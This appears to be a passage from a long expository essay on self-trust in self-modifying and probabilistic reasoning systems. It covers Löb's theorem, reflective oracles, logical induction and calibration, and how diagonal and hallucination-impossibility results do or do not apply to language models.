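The Gödel machine is the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber's design for a program that can rewrite any part of its own code. The program starts with a formal description of its aims and a component that searches for proofs. It makes a change only after this component has proved the change useful.

Fallenstein and Soares point out that their agent is essentially a Gödel machine if its default is to keep searching for rewrites it can prove are improvements. That default makes it very hard to prove that any rewrite is worthwhile. The machine has to compare its future with the rewrite to its future without it, and both futures contain further rewrites based on proofs it hasn't found yet. To count those rewrites as improvements, it would have to assume that whatever it proves later will be true, which is again the reflection principle.

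So the obstacle applies to the Gödel machine, but it doesn't rule out every rewrite. The machine may be able to justify a change whose benefit doesn't depend on later proofs, such as one that makes a subroutine faster without altering its results. An observer who trusts the machine's axioms has no reason to fear its rewrites, but the machine will probably reject many changes that the observer would approve.

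### Do agents need proofs?

In the Arbital essay *Stable self-improvement as an AI safety problem*, the AI researcher Paul Christiano argues that people trust themselves, as far as they do, because they have seen how often they turn out to be right, not because of an axiom. An agent could treat its own judgement like that of a wise colleague, as evidence that other evidence can outweigh. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022) makes the related point that Löb's theorem and similar results don't seem to prevent an estimation method from trusting itself if its conclusions remain open to revision.

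Christiano also thinks the practical problem is smaller than it looks. Earlier versions of a system can test their successors and watch them work. Few risky steps are needed, since ten improvements of 30% each would make a system more than 13 times as efficient, and by then its abilities would have made the original design work obsolete. If an AI estimates things as well as people do, it can also estimate how good a proposed successor would be, so people could leave the question to the AI.

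The last argument assumes that the AI's estimates are good, and nothing guarantees that. In the conjecture experiment of August 2026, for example, the model was far too optimistic about its own success. But no proof of soundness would fix poor calibration, so the experiment also supports Christiano's view that the important evidence is empirical.

Fallenstein and Soares agree that agents in the real world won't reason about their surroundings by formal proof. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence (2014)* explains that an agent reasoning this way must first assume how likely various environments are, so its proofs about the world are no more reliable than statistical estimates. But a designer who needs to be almost certain of some property of a successor's code has good reason to prove it. Fallenstein and Soares also reply that similar problems arise without proofs. Christiano and others had designed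 a system that uses probabilities to avoid the Löbian obstacle, but it turned out to have the procrastination paradox in almost the same form.

### Trust as having no wish to interfere

Recent work has moved from proofs to expected utility. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) say that one agent trusts another if it wouldn't prefer to modify the other agent, given the chance. The other agent can be the same agent at a later time. A design tiles if each stage trusts the later ones.

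Whether an agent has reason to modify itself depends on how it makes decisions. Suppose someone who can predict you perfectly tosses a fair coin. On heads, they ask you for $10. On tails, they give you $100, but only if you would have paid on heads. Agreeing in advance to pay is worth $45 on average. But once the coin has landed heads, paying only loses you $10. An agent that waits until then to decide will refuse, so before the toss it would prefer to rewrite itself into one that pays. Updateless decision theory avoids this conflict by choosing the action the agent would have chosen to commit to before it learned anything.

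In one version of this theory, the agent chooses a complete policy at the start, with a response to every possible observation. Demski and colleagues prove that if utility depends only on outward behaviour, such an agent never strictly prefers a policy that involves modifying itself, because some policy without self-modification always leads to the same behaviour. But this agent has already settled all its later actions and doesn't have to trust a successor, so the theorem doesn't cover Vingean reflection.

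Another version chooses one response at a time, which is more realistic but can leave an agent at odds with itself. For example, suppose an agent must choose twice between a green and a red button, and remembers the rules but not its first choice. It gets $10 for green both times, $5 for red both times and nothing for a mixture. If it thinks the other choice is red with a probability above 2/3, it does better to choose red, even though green twice would be best. An agent with this problem has a reason to change itself. To prove that the second version never strictly prefers to modify itself, Demski and colleagues therefore need several assumptions:

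- A self-modification changes the response to just one other observation, and can't trigger further modifications.
- Making the change is worth exactly as much as behaving the same outwardly and having had the new response all along.
- The agent knows that it follows this decision rule, though not which actions the rule will select.
- The agent is certain that the response it will choose for the other observation, taken by itself, also belongs to the best combination of responses.
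- The agent expects at least as much from "whatever response my calculation selects as best" as from the best particular response.

The theorem is Vingean because the agent doesn't know its later actions. But the last assumption is very strong. Demski and colleagues compare it to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you have found the move. It serves much the same purpose as the reflection principle in the Löbian argument, since it lets the agent value choices it hasn't examined as highly as if it had examined them. The assumption concerns expected values rather than provability, so Löb's theorem doesn't rule it out, but a computer with limited time may be unable to satisfy it.

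*Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax* relaxes this assumption. It lets the agent undervalue choices it hasn't made yet, as long as the average shortfall over time shrinks to zero as the agent learns. Both versions define trust by the agent's own expectations, so an agent with harmful goals or mistaken beliefs can also satisfy the definition.

### Changing the logic or checking each change

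*Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents (2024)* proposes a logic in which no one can derive Löb's theorem. Its agents know only true things but don't always know whether they know something. They never believe contradictions and have strong evidence for their beliefs. The logic assumes little about belief beyond this consistency. It omits C3's counterpart for belief, that whoever believes something believes that they believe it.

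This describes people better than the usual assumptions do, but it doesn't remove the obstacle when the successor is a program. The logic attaches "the agent knows that" directly to sentences, as in Carlson's machine. But the successor is given as code, and "this code acts only on proofs in T" is a statement of arithmetic about T. To conclude that what those proofs establish is true, the agent needs the reflection principle for T, and Löb's theorem applies as before.

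*A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection* (Amin, 2026) describes a way to check each change to a running system as it is proposed, rather than approve all future changes in advance. Anyone, including a language model, may propose a change, but must supply a proof that it has a required property. A small checker, called the gate, admits the change only if the proof is valid. In Amin's working example, the system is a programming-language interpreter, and the gate requires a Lean proof that the change extends the language without altering what it already does. The gate admits a change that lets a number be used as a function that multiplies itself by the numbers after it, so (2 3 4) gives 24, while (+ 1 2) still gives 3. It rejects a change that would double every numerical result. The gate's own rules can also change, but only through another gate one level up.

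The Löbian obstacle arises when an agent has to vouch for proofs that it hasn't seen. Amin's gate checks every proof before allowing a change, so it doesn't need a general principle that whatever is provable is true. But every change has to wait until someone has proved the required property, and the people who install the gate have to choose that property and decide for themselves whether to trust Lean.

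## Can a system trust itself by using probabilities instead of proofs?

Amin's gate has to wait for a proof, but a system that uses probabilities can act sooner, for example on a claim to which it assigns a probability of 95%. To judge its own reliability, it also needs probabilities for claims about its own probabilities. Some of those claims are awkward, such as "my probability for this sentence is below 1/2".

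### Filling in the jump

Suppose a newspaper publishes the probability x that a bank will fail this year, and the forecast frightens the bank's customers. If this makes the true probability 0.1 + 0.6x, the newspaper can still be right by publishing 0.25, because 0.1 + 0.6 × 0.25 = 0.25. An accurate forecast is a fixed point of the function g that turns the published number into the true one.

Brouwer's theorem guarantees such a number whenever g is a continuous map from [0, 1] to itself. Since g(0) is at least 0 and g(1) is at most 1, the difference g(x) − x starts at or above 0 and ends at or below 0. It changes without jumps, so it must equal 0 somewhere.

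For the sentence "my probability for this sentence is below 1/2", g does have a jump, at x = 1/2. If x is below 1/2, the sentence is true and g(x) is 1. Otherwise it is false and g(x) is 0, so no x satisfies g(x) = x.

Shizuo Kakutani extended Brouwer's theorem to maps that give each x a set of acceptable values instead of a single value. A fixed point is then an x that belongs to its own set. On the interval, the theorem requires each set to be a non-empty interval (a single point counts) and the graph to be closed, meaning that a limit of acceptable pairs is also acceptable. If we fill in the jump by making every value from 0 to 1 acceptable at x = 1/2, the map meets these conditions and 1/2 is a fixed point.

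But this changes the problem. If the system's probability is exactly 1/2, the sentence is false, so it is not obvious why any probability other than 0 should be acceptable. Researchers have justified the change by assuming that the system cannot know its own probability exactly, that it answers at random, or that the people who bet against it must react gradually to its probabilities.

### A system that is slightly unsure of its own probabilities

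Tarski's theorem shows that a consistent theory with enough arithmetic cannot contain a full truth predicate for its own language. In 2013, Paul Christiano, Eliezer Yudkowsky, Marcello Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász found that such a language can still contain a symbol for the probabilities of its own sentences. MIRI's *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (2013) presents this as an alternative to leaving some sentences neither true nor false, because that approach doesn't limit how many sentences lack a truth value.

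The construction starts with a theory T, such as set theory, and adds a symbol P to its language. The goal is to give every sentence a probability, including sentences that contain P. The probabilities have to be coherent, which means that they match some way of distributing a total weight of 1 over all the complete and consistent descriptions of a world in which T holds. The probability of a sentence is the total weight of the descriptions in which it is true, so every theorem of T has probability 1.

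The symbol P also has to describe the system's actual probabilities. Ideally, the probability of a sentence S would lie between a and b if and only if the system was certain that it did. *Walkthrough of “Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic”* shows why this is impossible. The diagonal lemma gives a sentence that T proves equivalent to "my probability is below 1". If the sentence's probability is below 1, the system is certain of that, and so gives the sentence probability 1. If its probability is 1, the system is certain that the probability is below 1, so by the condition the probability is below 1.

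Christiano and his co-authors therefore keep only one half. For every sentence S and all fractions a and b:

> If a < P(S) < b, then the system gives probability 1 to the sentence "a < P(S) < b".

Yudkowsky's announcement of the result, *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic*, illustrates the condition with a sentence, G: "You assign this statement a probability less than 30%."

1. Suppose P(G) is below 0.3. Then the system is certain that it is below 0.3, which is what G states. So P(G) is 1, a contradiction.
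2. Suppose P(G) is above 0.3. Then the system is certain that it is above 0.3, and so certain that G is false. So P(G) is 0, again a contradiction.
3. So P(G) is exactly 0.3.

The same argument works for any threshold p above 0 and up to 1, so G must get exactly p.

Since G states that P(G) is below 0.3, the system gives a 30% probability to "P(G) is below 0.3" and 70% to "P(G) is 0.3 or more". It is certain that P(G) lies between 0.2999 and 0.3001, and within any narrower range around 0.3. But it can't be certain that P(G) is exactly 0.3, because it would then be certain that G is false. In the descriptions where G is true, P(G) is below 0.3 by an infinitesimal amount, smaller than any positive fraction. The system's uncertainty about which side of the threshold P(G) is on fills in the jump.

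An outside observer can see that P(G) is exactly 0.3, so G is false. With a threshold of 0.9, the system would give 90% probability to a false sentence, and with a threshold of 1 it would be certain of one. *Axioms for Typefree Subjective Probability* (2022) explains why some sacrifice of this kind is necessary. Two natural principles, that whatever is certain is true and that whatever one can prove is certain, together lead to a contradiction by an argument much like the liar paradox. Christiano and his co-authors give up the first principle. *How to express selfreferential probability* instead adapts the philosopher Saul Kripke's theory of truth. For some sentences, the resulting theory may show only that their probability is at least 0 and at most 1.

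### Why the probabilities exist but no program can compute them

The proof that suitable probabilities exist uses an infinite-dimensional version of Kakutani's theorem:

1. Let A be the set of all coherent assignments of probabilities in which T has probability 1. Each assignment is a point in a cube with one dimension for each sentence. A is non-empty, closed and convex, and it is compact because the cube is.
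2. For each assignment P in A, list all the true statements about it of the form "a < P(S) < b". Let f(P) be the set of assignments in A that give everything on this list probability 1.
3. T places no restrictions on the new symbol, so f(P) is never empty. It is also convex, because a mixture of two assignments that are certain of the list is certain of it too.
4. The graph of f is closed. If a sequence of assignments approaches P, and P(S) lies strictly between a and b, then from some point on the assignments in the sequence give S a probability between a and b too. Anything that was certain of this along the sequence is still certain of it in the limit.
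5. So some P belongs to f(P). It is certain of every true statement of this form about itself.

Step 4 shows why the condition can't cover exact values. The numbers 0.29, 0.299, 0.2999 and so on all differ from 0.3, but their limit is 0.3. A system that had to be certain whether its probability equals 0.3 would have to be certain of "no" at every number in the sequence and certain of "yes" at the limit.

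The proof gives no method for finding P, and no program can compute these probabilities even roughly. Suppose a program could compute them to within 0.1. A version of CONTRARY could use this program to estimate the probability that CONTRARY will answer "yes", then answer "no" if the estimate was at least 1/2 and "yes" otherwise. T can prove CONTRARY's answer by following the calculation step by step, so the correct probability is 1 if the answer is "yes" and 0 if it is "no". In either case the estimate is off by at least 1/2, which contradicts the assumption that the program is accurate to within 0.1.

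The system also can't be certain that it satisfies the reflection condition in general. If it were, and knew that its probabilities were coherent, it could follow the argument about the sentence "my probability is below 1" and conclude that the sentence has probability 1 and is therefore false. It would then have to give the sentence probability 0, even though its probability is 1. Christiano's system has accurate beliefs about each of its probabilities, up to an infinitesimal error, but it isn't certain that this holds for all of them.

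The condition also doesn't guarantee sensible decisions. A commenter on Yudkowsky's announcement imagines an agent that can take either $5 or a gamble that pays $10 if a self-referring sentence G is false and nothing if it is true. G states that its own probability is below 0.1, so its probability is 0.1 and the gamble is worth $9 on average. But if the agent is practically certain that it will take the $5, the condition allows it to believe almost anything about what would be true if it gambled. It can believe that G would then probably be true. That makes the $5 look better, so the agent takes it, as it predicted. Another commenter, who had run into similar problems, agreed that the condition is too weak for agents that choose in this way.

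### An oracle that may answer at random

Suppose two programs play Matching Pennies, in which one player wants the coins to match and the other wants them to differ. Each program can read the other's source code. If each tries to predict the other by running it, neither ever finishes. Adding an oracle, an imaginary device that answers a certain kind of question in one step, doesn't necessarily help. An oracle for the halting problem can predict ordinary programs, but players that consult the oracle are no longer ordinary programs, so it may not be able to predict them.

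Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano (2015), in *Reflective Oracles*, describe an oracle that answers questions about machines that can consult the same oracle. The machines can also toss coins, so their output may be random. A question consists of a machine M and a fraction p, and asks whether M returns 1 with probability greater than p. For machines that always finish and return 0 or 1, the rules are:

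- If the probability is above p, the oracle answers 1.
- If the probability is below p, the oracle answers 0.
- If the probability is exactly p, the oracle may give either answer, and may choose at random with any odds.

Suppose a machine asks the oracle about itself with p = 0.8 and returns the opposite of the answer. If the oracle answers 1 with probability q, the machine returns 1 with probability 1 − q. If 1 − q were above 0.8, the oracle would always answer 1, so the machine would never return 1. If it were below 0.8, the oracle would always answer 0, so the machine would always return 1. Both cases are contradictory, so 1 − q is exactly 0.8, and the oracle answers 1 with probability 0.2.

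The machines can use this oracle to predict one another. To find the probability that M returns 1, a machine first queries the oracle with a threshold of 1/2, then with 1/4 or 3/4 depending on the answer, and so on. Each answer halves the range of possible values. A random answer doesn't cause an error, because the oracle answers randomly only when the probability equals the threshold, which belongs to both halves.

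To choose between two actions, an agent needs just one question. In Matching Pennies, let a win be worth 1 and a loss 0. The player who wants the coins to match builds a machine that returns 1 with this probability:

> (value of heads − value of tails + 1) / 2

If the opponent shows heads with probability r, heads is worth r to the player and tails is worth 1 − r, so the result is r. The player asks the oracle whether this result is greater than 1/2 and shows heads if the answer is 1. The opponent uses the same method with the opposite aim. If either player favoured one side of the coin, the other player would exploit it and the first would then switch, so the only consistent outcome is that both show heads half the time.

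This is the game's Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player can do better by changing only their own. Fallenstein and colleagues prove that agents of this kind always play a Nash equilibrium, and that for every Nash equilibrium of a game there is a reflective oracle that leads the agents to play it. Their proof that reflective oracles exist again uses Kakutani's theorem. Here, the oracle can answer at random at the threshold, which fills in the jump.

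An ordinary program can't serve as the oracle, even if it can toss coins. If it could, a machine could use the program's text to calculate how likely the program was to answer 1 when asked about that machine with p = 1/2. The machine could then return 0 if that probability was at least 1/2, and 1 otherwise, so the program's answer would be wrong at least half the time. Randomness therefore works only because the machines have to query the oracle and can't calculate its exact odds.

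Some of this can still be computed. If a finite list of machines consult the oracle only about one another, and only a limited number of times, their questions can be turned into an ordinary game. Any method of finding the game's equilibria also finds suitable odds for the oracle. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) uses reflective oracles to find strategies for players who may know neither the game nor their opponents' strategies. A program can compute these strategies in the limit, which means its successive approximations approach the right result, though there may be no way to tell how close they are.

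### A complete table without silence

The converse of Lawvere's theorem requires a table that contains every permitted pattern of verdicts. We can use reflective oracles to build one whose verdicts are probabilities. The entry in row a and column x is the probability that machine a returns 1 when given the text of machine x.

Some machines run forever and return nothing, which would leave gaps in the table. But Fallenstein and colleagues also prove that some oracles answer as if every machine, even one that may never finish, returned 1 with a definite probability. One machine can therefore fill in the whole table. It picks a random number between 0 and 1, digit by digit, and queries the oracle about a's probability of returning 1 on x until the answers show which of the two numbers is larger. It returns 1 if a's probability is larger, and so returns 1 with exactly that probability.

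This table has a row for every pattern of probabilities that these machines can produce, including the swapped diagonal. The machine for that row returns the opposite of each machine's verdict on itself, so its verdict on itself is 1 with probability 1/2. The corresponding assessor in Scott's D∞ could give no verdict on itself, but here randomness makes it possible for every entry to have a value.

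This answers the converse question only for patterns that machines with the oracle can compute. *Formal Open Problem in Decision Theory* asks for a space of agents whose table contains every continuous pattern, which is a different requirement.

### Prices that no efficient trader can exploit

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) describes an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical sentences and revises them each day. The paper treats each probability as the market price of a share that pays $1 if the sentence is true. A separate process slowly proves theorems from a theory such as PA, and each theorem becomes available to the market once it is proved.

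A trader is a program that decides each day how many shares to buy or sell at each possible price. It must be efficient, which means the number of steps it takes on day n is bounded by some polynomial in n. We value its shares in every way that the theorems found so far allow. The trader exploits the market if its possible losses stay within some fixed limit but its possible gains have no limit.

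For example, suppose the price of "1 + 1 = 2" is always 50 cents, and a trader buys one share each day. The trader risks some money until the theorem appears, and from then on gains 50 cents a day forever. A trader can also exploit the market without buying a provable sentence. If PA proves "A or B" but neither A nor B, ten shares in A at 20 cents and ten in B at 30 cents cost $5. Together they are worth at least $10, because at least one of the two sentences must be true.

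A logical inductor is a market that no efficient trader can exploit. To build one, Garrabrant and colleagues combine all efficient traders into a single large one. Each gets a budget, so that none can lose too much, and a weight, so that the combined trades remain finite. If any trader could exploit the market, the combined trader could too. The program then sets the day's prices as follows:

1. Start with any prices and see what the combined trader would do.
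2. Raise the price of each sentence that the trader would buy and lower the price of each one it would sell, keeping all prices between $0 and $1.
3. This adjustment is a continuous map from a cube to itself. By Brouwer's theorem, some set of prices stays the same under the adjustment.
4. At those prices, the trader buys only at $1 and sells only at $0, so it can't make a profit.
5. Search through fractions for prices so close to these that the trader can gain at most 1/2ⁿ dollars on day n. Over all days, its gains then add up to no more than $1.

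Step 3 requires traders to react continuously to prices. Without this requirement, a trader could buy the sentence "my price today is below 50 cents" whenever its price was below 50 cents and sell it otherwise, so it would want to trade at every price. A trader that has to move gradually from buying to selling does neither at some price in between. Garrabrant and colleagues interpret the requirement as a limit on how precisely traders can see prices.

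We can also write a series of sentences, one for each day n, stating "my price on day n is below 80 cents". If the price were noticeably below 80 cents on infinitely many days, traders could profit by buying on those days, because the sentences would be true. If it were noticeably above on infinitely many days, they could profit by selling. The prices therefore approach 80 cents, eventually so closely that efficient traders can't predict which side they will fall on. In Christiano's system, the corresponding sentence has probability exactly 0.8 and is false. In this series, some sentences are true and others false, and the share that are true keeps returning to about 80%.

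### What the self-trust theorem guarantees

A logical inductor also assigns probabilities to its own future prices. Roughly, the self-trust theorem is that if it assumes its price for a sentence S will be above p on some later day, it gives S a probability of at least p today, up to an error that shrinks to zero as the days go by. For example, a system that otherwise considers S unlikely still gives it a probability of at least about 95% on the assumption that it will later consider S more than 95% likely.

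The exact statement needs an indicator I, which is 1 if the later price is clearly above p, 0 if it isn't above p, and in between if it is only just above:

> (expected value today of I, counting only cases where S is true) ≥ p × (expected value today of I), up to a shrinking error

The indicator has to change gradually because the self-trust principle would be false with a sharp cutoff. Let S state "my later price will be below 50 cents". If we assume that the later price will be 50 cents or more, S is certainly false, so the system should disagree with its future self, as a logical inductor does. But if we assume only that the later price will be extremely close to 50 cents, the inductor gives S a probability of about 1/2. It can trust its future judgement in general while recognising that its future price for a paradoxical sentence will be wrong.

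Löb's theorem rules out this kind of trust for an agent that acts on proofs. Such an agent needs to be certain, for every statement S, that if its successor proves S, then S is true. The logical inductor only needs to assign S a high probability, and its trust doesn't extend to an exact probability threshold.

However, a system's trust in itself is not evidence that it is reliable. The theorem holds for every logical inductor over a consistent theory with enough arithmetic, even if the theory proves false statements. One such theory is PA with the added axiom "PA is inconsistent". A logical inductor over that theory would assign a probability approaching 1 to PA being inconsistent, and would trust its future prices as much as any other logical inductor trusts its own.

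A logical inductor's beliefs about the consistency of its own theory are more modest. If the theory is consistent, then for any computable function f, however fast it grows, the probability the inductor assigns on day n to "no proof with at most f(n) symbols ends in a contradiction" approaches 1. But its probability for "no proof of any length ends in a contradiction" converges to a value strictly between 0 and 1, assuming that the theory proves neither this sentence nor its negation. So the system comes to expect that any particular search for a contradiction will fail, without becoming certain that none exists.

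The same applies to claims that a program is always right. The program R, which answers whether numbers are prime, is always correct exactly when another program P never stops. If P never stops but the theory can't prove it, the logical inductor doesn't become certain that R is always correct, however many right answers it sees. Garrabrant and colleagues point out that no computable method can both become coherent in the limit and become certain of every true general claim as it sees more examples.

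### Why the limit tells us little about today

All these guarantees are about the long run. We could replace the prices on a logical inductor's first million days with nonsense, and the result would still be a logical inductor, because a trader can gain only a limited amount from a million days of bad prices. So we can't infer anything about a system's prices on any particular day just from knowing that it is a logical inductor.

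Garrabrant and colleagues prove that no program can calculate, in general, how long to wait before the prices become reliable. Suppose a program could name, for each theorem and each margin, a day after which the theorem's price would always be within that margin of $1. We could then decide whether any sentence is a theorem by running two searches side by side. One would look for a proof, and the other would try smaller and smaller margins, checking whether the price was still too low after the named day. The first search succeeds if the sentence is a theorem, and the second succeeds if it isn't, because its price then settles below $1. But no program can decide in general which sentences are theorems of a theory such as PA.

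A bound may still exist for a restricted set of questions, and a system may do well long before anyone can prove that it will. But we would have to show this by testing the system or by making a separate argument about those questions. Garrabrant and colleagues call their algorithm impractical because it uses computing power very inefficiently.

### A coherent forecaster expects to be calibrated

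In 1982, the statistician Philip Dawid studied a related problem with calibration. He considered a forecaster who starts with coherent probabilities for all possible sequences of rainy and dry days. Each evening, the forecaster updates on the weather so far and announces the probability of rain the next day. Dawid proved that such a forecaster must be certain, in advance, of being well calibrated in the long run.

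The proof starts from each day's error, which is the outcome (1 for rain, 0 for dry) minus the forecast. According to the forecaster's own probabilities, this error averages 0 whatever happened on previous days, so positive and negative errors tend to cancel out. The forecaster expects the average error over 10,000 days to typically be within about 0.005 of 0, and is certain that the average approaches 0 as the days continue forever. The same holds if we check only some of the days, such as those with a forecast near 70%, as long as we pick each day without using its outcome and keep picking days forever.

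The certainty comes from the forecaster's assumptions. If someone believes that every day has an independent 70% chance of rain, they are certain that it will rain on 70% of days in the long run, even though it may rain on only 40%. Dawid found the result troubling because real forecasters are often badly calibrated, and it would be unreasonable for them to rule out that they are.

One reply is that a sensible forecaster would consider many possible rates of rain and learn from experience. Laplace's rule does this. After k rainy days out of n, it gives the next day a probability of (k + 1)/(n + 2), which is what a coherent forecaster would announce who began by considering every rate equally likely. But suppose that dry and rainy days simply alternate:

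| Day | Forecast of rain | Weather |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | dry |
| 2 | 1/3 | rain |
| 3 | 1/2 | dry |
| 4 | 2/5 | rain |
| 5 | 1/2 | dry |
| 6 | 3/7 | rain |

On odd days, the forecast is 1/2 and it never rains. On even days, the forecast is below 1/2 and it always rains. The forecaster was certain it would be calibrated, and it was wrong. This doesn't contradict Dawid's theorem, because the forecaster initially gave this sequence probability 0.

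### No forecaster is calibrated on every sequence

A forecaster that added alternating weather to its list of possibilities would soon notice the pattern. But in 1985 the statistician David Oakes showed that no such improvement works for every sequence. For any forecaster that calculates each forecast from the past, there is a sequence in which it rains exactly when the forecast is below 1/2. The days with forecasts below 1/2 are then all rainy, and the rest are all dry. At least one of these groups is infinite, and its forecasts are wrong by at least 1/2 on average.

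The outcome is again given by the function with a jump, which is 1 if the forecast is below 1/2 and 0 otherwise. When the forecasts come from Laplace's rule, this function produces the alternating weather in the table.

The usual reply is that the weather doesn't depend on forecasts. The sequence that defeats a forecaster is built from that forecaster's own calculations, and there is normally no reason to expect such a sequence to occur. This reply has limits, because a crude forecaster can fail on a sequence as simple as the alternating days. The sequence that defeats a better forecaster is usually more complicated. The objection is also more serious when the outcome depends on the forecast, as with the bank, or when a system predicts its own behaviour.

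Another reply is that the test is too sharp. In the table, calibration fails because we separate forecasts of exactly 1/2 from forecasts just below it. If we group all forecasts near 1/2 together, it rains on about half of those days, as forecast. Sham Kakade and Dean Foster showed in 2004 that a forecaster that uses no randomness can be calibrated on every sequence if the test has to treat nearby forecasts similarly. Their method finds a fixed point each day, much like the market maker in logical induction. A logical inductor's prices for "my price today is below 50 cents" behave in the same way. They fail the sharp test completely, since the sentence is true whenever the price is below 50 cents and false otherwise. A trader can't exploit this if their trades have to change gradually as the price changes.

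Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra showed in 1998 that a forecaster who picks each forecast partly at random can be calibrated, to any desired precision, on every sequence of outcomes. This holds even if an opponent chooses each day's outcome knowing the forecaster's method and all past forecasts, but not that day's random choice. For instance, if the forecaster switches at random between 49% and 51%, the opponent can't tell in advance whether the next forecast will be above or below 50%.

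Foster and Vohra's method needs no knowledge of the weather, because it works by correcting its own past errors. A good long-run calibration record is therefore not enough to show that a forecaster understands its subject.

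## Do these theorems limit trained AI models?

A language model is a program, so any theorem about all programs applies to it. But most of these theorems show only that a program must fail on some input, and a model may never receive that input. How much these theorems limit a real model depends on which of their assumptions it satisfies and which inputs cause it to fail.

### Fitting a language model into the table

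A language model takes a text and computes a probability for each possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. Software then picks a token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process. The model computes the probabilities using numbers called weights, which normally stay fixed after training.

Let E(a, x) be a model's reply, "yes" or "no", when it is given an instruction a and a text x to assess. In the table of these replies, each instruction has a row and, because it is also a text, a column. By Lawvere's theorem, some pattern of replies appears in no row. For example, no model can follow the instruction "Give the opposite of the reply you would give if this text were your instruction" for every text, because when the text is the instruction itself, the model would have to give the opposite of its own reply. This holds for models of any size,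 provided they always reply "yes" or "no" and give the same reply to the same input. This limit is harmless, since nobody needs a model to follow that instruction.

Turing's theorem about halting and Rice's theorem about program behaviour assume programs with no fixed limit on input length or running time. A language model can read only a limited number of tokens at once, so it accepts finitely many inputs. If its output is also limited, it always stops. Neither theorem then rules out checking its reply to every prompt in principle. In practice there are too many prompts to check, since a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10⁵⁰ prompts of just ten tokens.

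A limited context also prevents a model from reading its own program, since 100 billion weights don't fit into a million tokens. But a question can refer to the model by name, and the surrounding software can fetch a verdict from the model's assessor, much as the instruction ASK does. Sung extends the claim about machines with a time limit to circuits of fixed depth, which fairly describe how a model computes one token. Such a circuit can't simulate itself step by step and then do further work, but it may be able to predict its own answer without simulating itself.

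Most models pick tokens partly at random, so the same question can get different verdicts. This randomness doesn't make an assessor reliable about every program. Suppose ASSESS returns "correct" with probability p, independently on each run. CONTRARY obtains a verdict and does the opposite, so a second verdict is right only if it differs from the one CONTRARY received. This happens with probability 2p(1 − p), which is at most 1/2. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov and colleagues, 2026) proves a similar result for an automated gate that decides whether an AI system should install a proposed update. No randomized gate can be right with probability at least 2/3 about every update.

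A model can also reply "don't know", but Imamura (2026), in *Hallucination, abstention, and computable inseparability*, shows that a system that never gives a wrong answer has to leave some answerable questions open. Imamura's example concerns the sentences that a theory such as PA either proves or refutes. Suppose a program always replies "yes", "no" or "don't know" when we ask whether a sentence is true, and is never wrong. By the diagonal lemma, there is a sentence D that PA proves equivalent to "the program does not reply 'yes' to D". The reply "yes" would make D false, and "no" would make it true, so the program has to reply "don't know". D is then true, and PA can prove it by following the program's calculation. Imamura stresses that this is a worst-case result and gives no estimate of how often real models err. The limit doesn't apply to some subjects, such as arithmetic with addition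 alone, where an algorithm can decide every sentence, though a language model won't necessarily carry it out.

Tools can restore the assumptions that a limited context removes. A model that can write programs, run them and save the results in files has no fixed memory limit, if we treat its storage as unlimited. Deciding whether the whole system will ever finish a task is then as hard as deciding whether a program stops. The model may also be able to use its tools to consult its own assessor before it answers.

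Löb's theorem needs a different assumption, that the system accepts a claim only when it has proved it in a fixed theory. *Diminishing Returns in Expanding Generative Models and Godel-Tarski-Lob Limits* (2026) uses the theorem to derive limits on self-verification for generative models, but its argument is about what a formal theory proves. A language model can write "all my answers are true" without proving it, and Löb's theorem doesn't prevent that sentence from being correct.

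### A world built to make the model wrong

People say that a language model hallucinates when it presents something false as fact. Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024), in *Hallucination is Inevitable*, tried to prove that no amount of training can eliminate this. They treat a model as a program that always returns a text, and assume that every question has exactly one correct answer. Any other answer counts as a hallucination. Their proof uses the diagonal directly:

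1. List all the models under consideration, at every stage of their training, as h₀, h₁, h₂ and so on. List all possible questions as s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on.
2. Let the correct answer to s₀ be something other than h₀'s answer, let the correct answer to s₁ be something other than h₁'s answer, and continue in this way.
3. Every model on the list is now wrong about at least one question.

Xu and colleagues make every model wrong infinitely often by defining the correct answer to each question sₙ so that it differs from the answers of models h₀ through hₙ. The model h₅, for example, is wrong about s₅ and every later question, so it can be right about at most five questions. They conclude that hallucination is also inevitable in the real world, because their formal world is a part of it.

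That conclusion doesn't follow, because in the proof the correct answers are chosen after the models, purely to contradict them. If one of the models replied that sharks are fish, the "correct" answer to that question might be that they aren't. The theorem shows that for every list of models there is some imaginary world in which they all make mistakes, but not that they all make mistakes in ours. The correct answers in the imaginary world are computable, so some program that isn't on the list gets every question right there.

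The remaining result is that no training method can learn every possible computable truth from examples. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem for individual models doesn't apply when a model can draw on outside knowledge or tools. They also allow a model to decline any number of questions, but point out that any answer it gives to a question it hasn't seen in training is wrong in some imaginary world.

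Other papers repeat the argument with variations. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) concludes from it that models free of hallucination are "mathematically impossible". *Hallucination as a Computational Boundary* (2025) allows for random outputs and several correct answers. In its version, each model has a "nemesis" question, to which every answer is correct except the model's most likely one. This is a weak limit, because a model that chose among ten answers with equal probability would be wrong only 10% of the time, even on its nemesis question.

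In *Hallucination is Inevitable for LLMs with the Open World Assumption*, Bowen Xu (2025) objects that real inputs have limited length, so there are finitely many of them and a training set could in theory include them all. He also objects to counting "I don't know" as a wrong answer.

Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, accept that a model may answer infinitely many questions wrongly but point out that its errors can still be rare. Suppose people ask question 1 half the time, question 2 a quarter of the time, question 3 an eighth of the time, and so on. A model that is wrong about every question after the twentieth will still answer wrongly less than once in a million times. Suzuki and colleagues prove that enough correct training examples can make a model's probability of error as small as one likes, whatever the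 correct answers are. The model in their proof memorises the examples and needs too many of them to be practical, but the result shows that the diagonal argument can't explain a high error rate.

Their proof assumes that later questions come from the same distribution as the training examples. Bowen Xu thinks errors are inevitable because this assumption fails. The future may differ from the past, and no finite set of examples settles how to answer a new kind of question. A second model trained to detect errors has the same problem. This argument involves no self-reference and is a much better reason to expect mistakes.

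### Accuracy, trust and human-level reasoning

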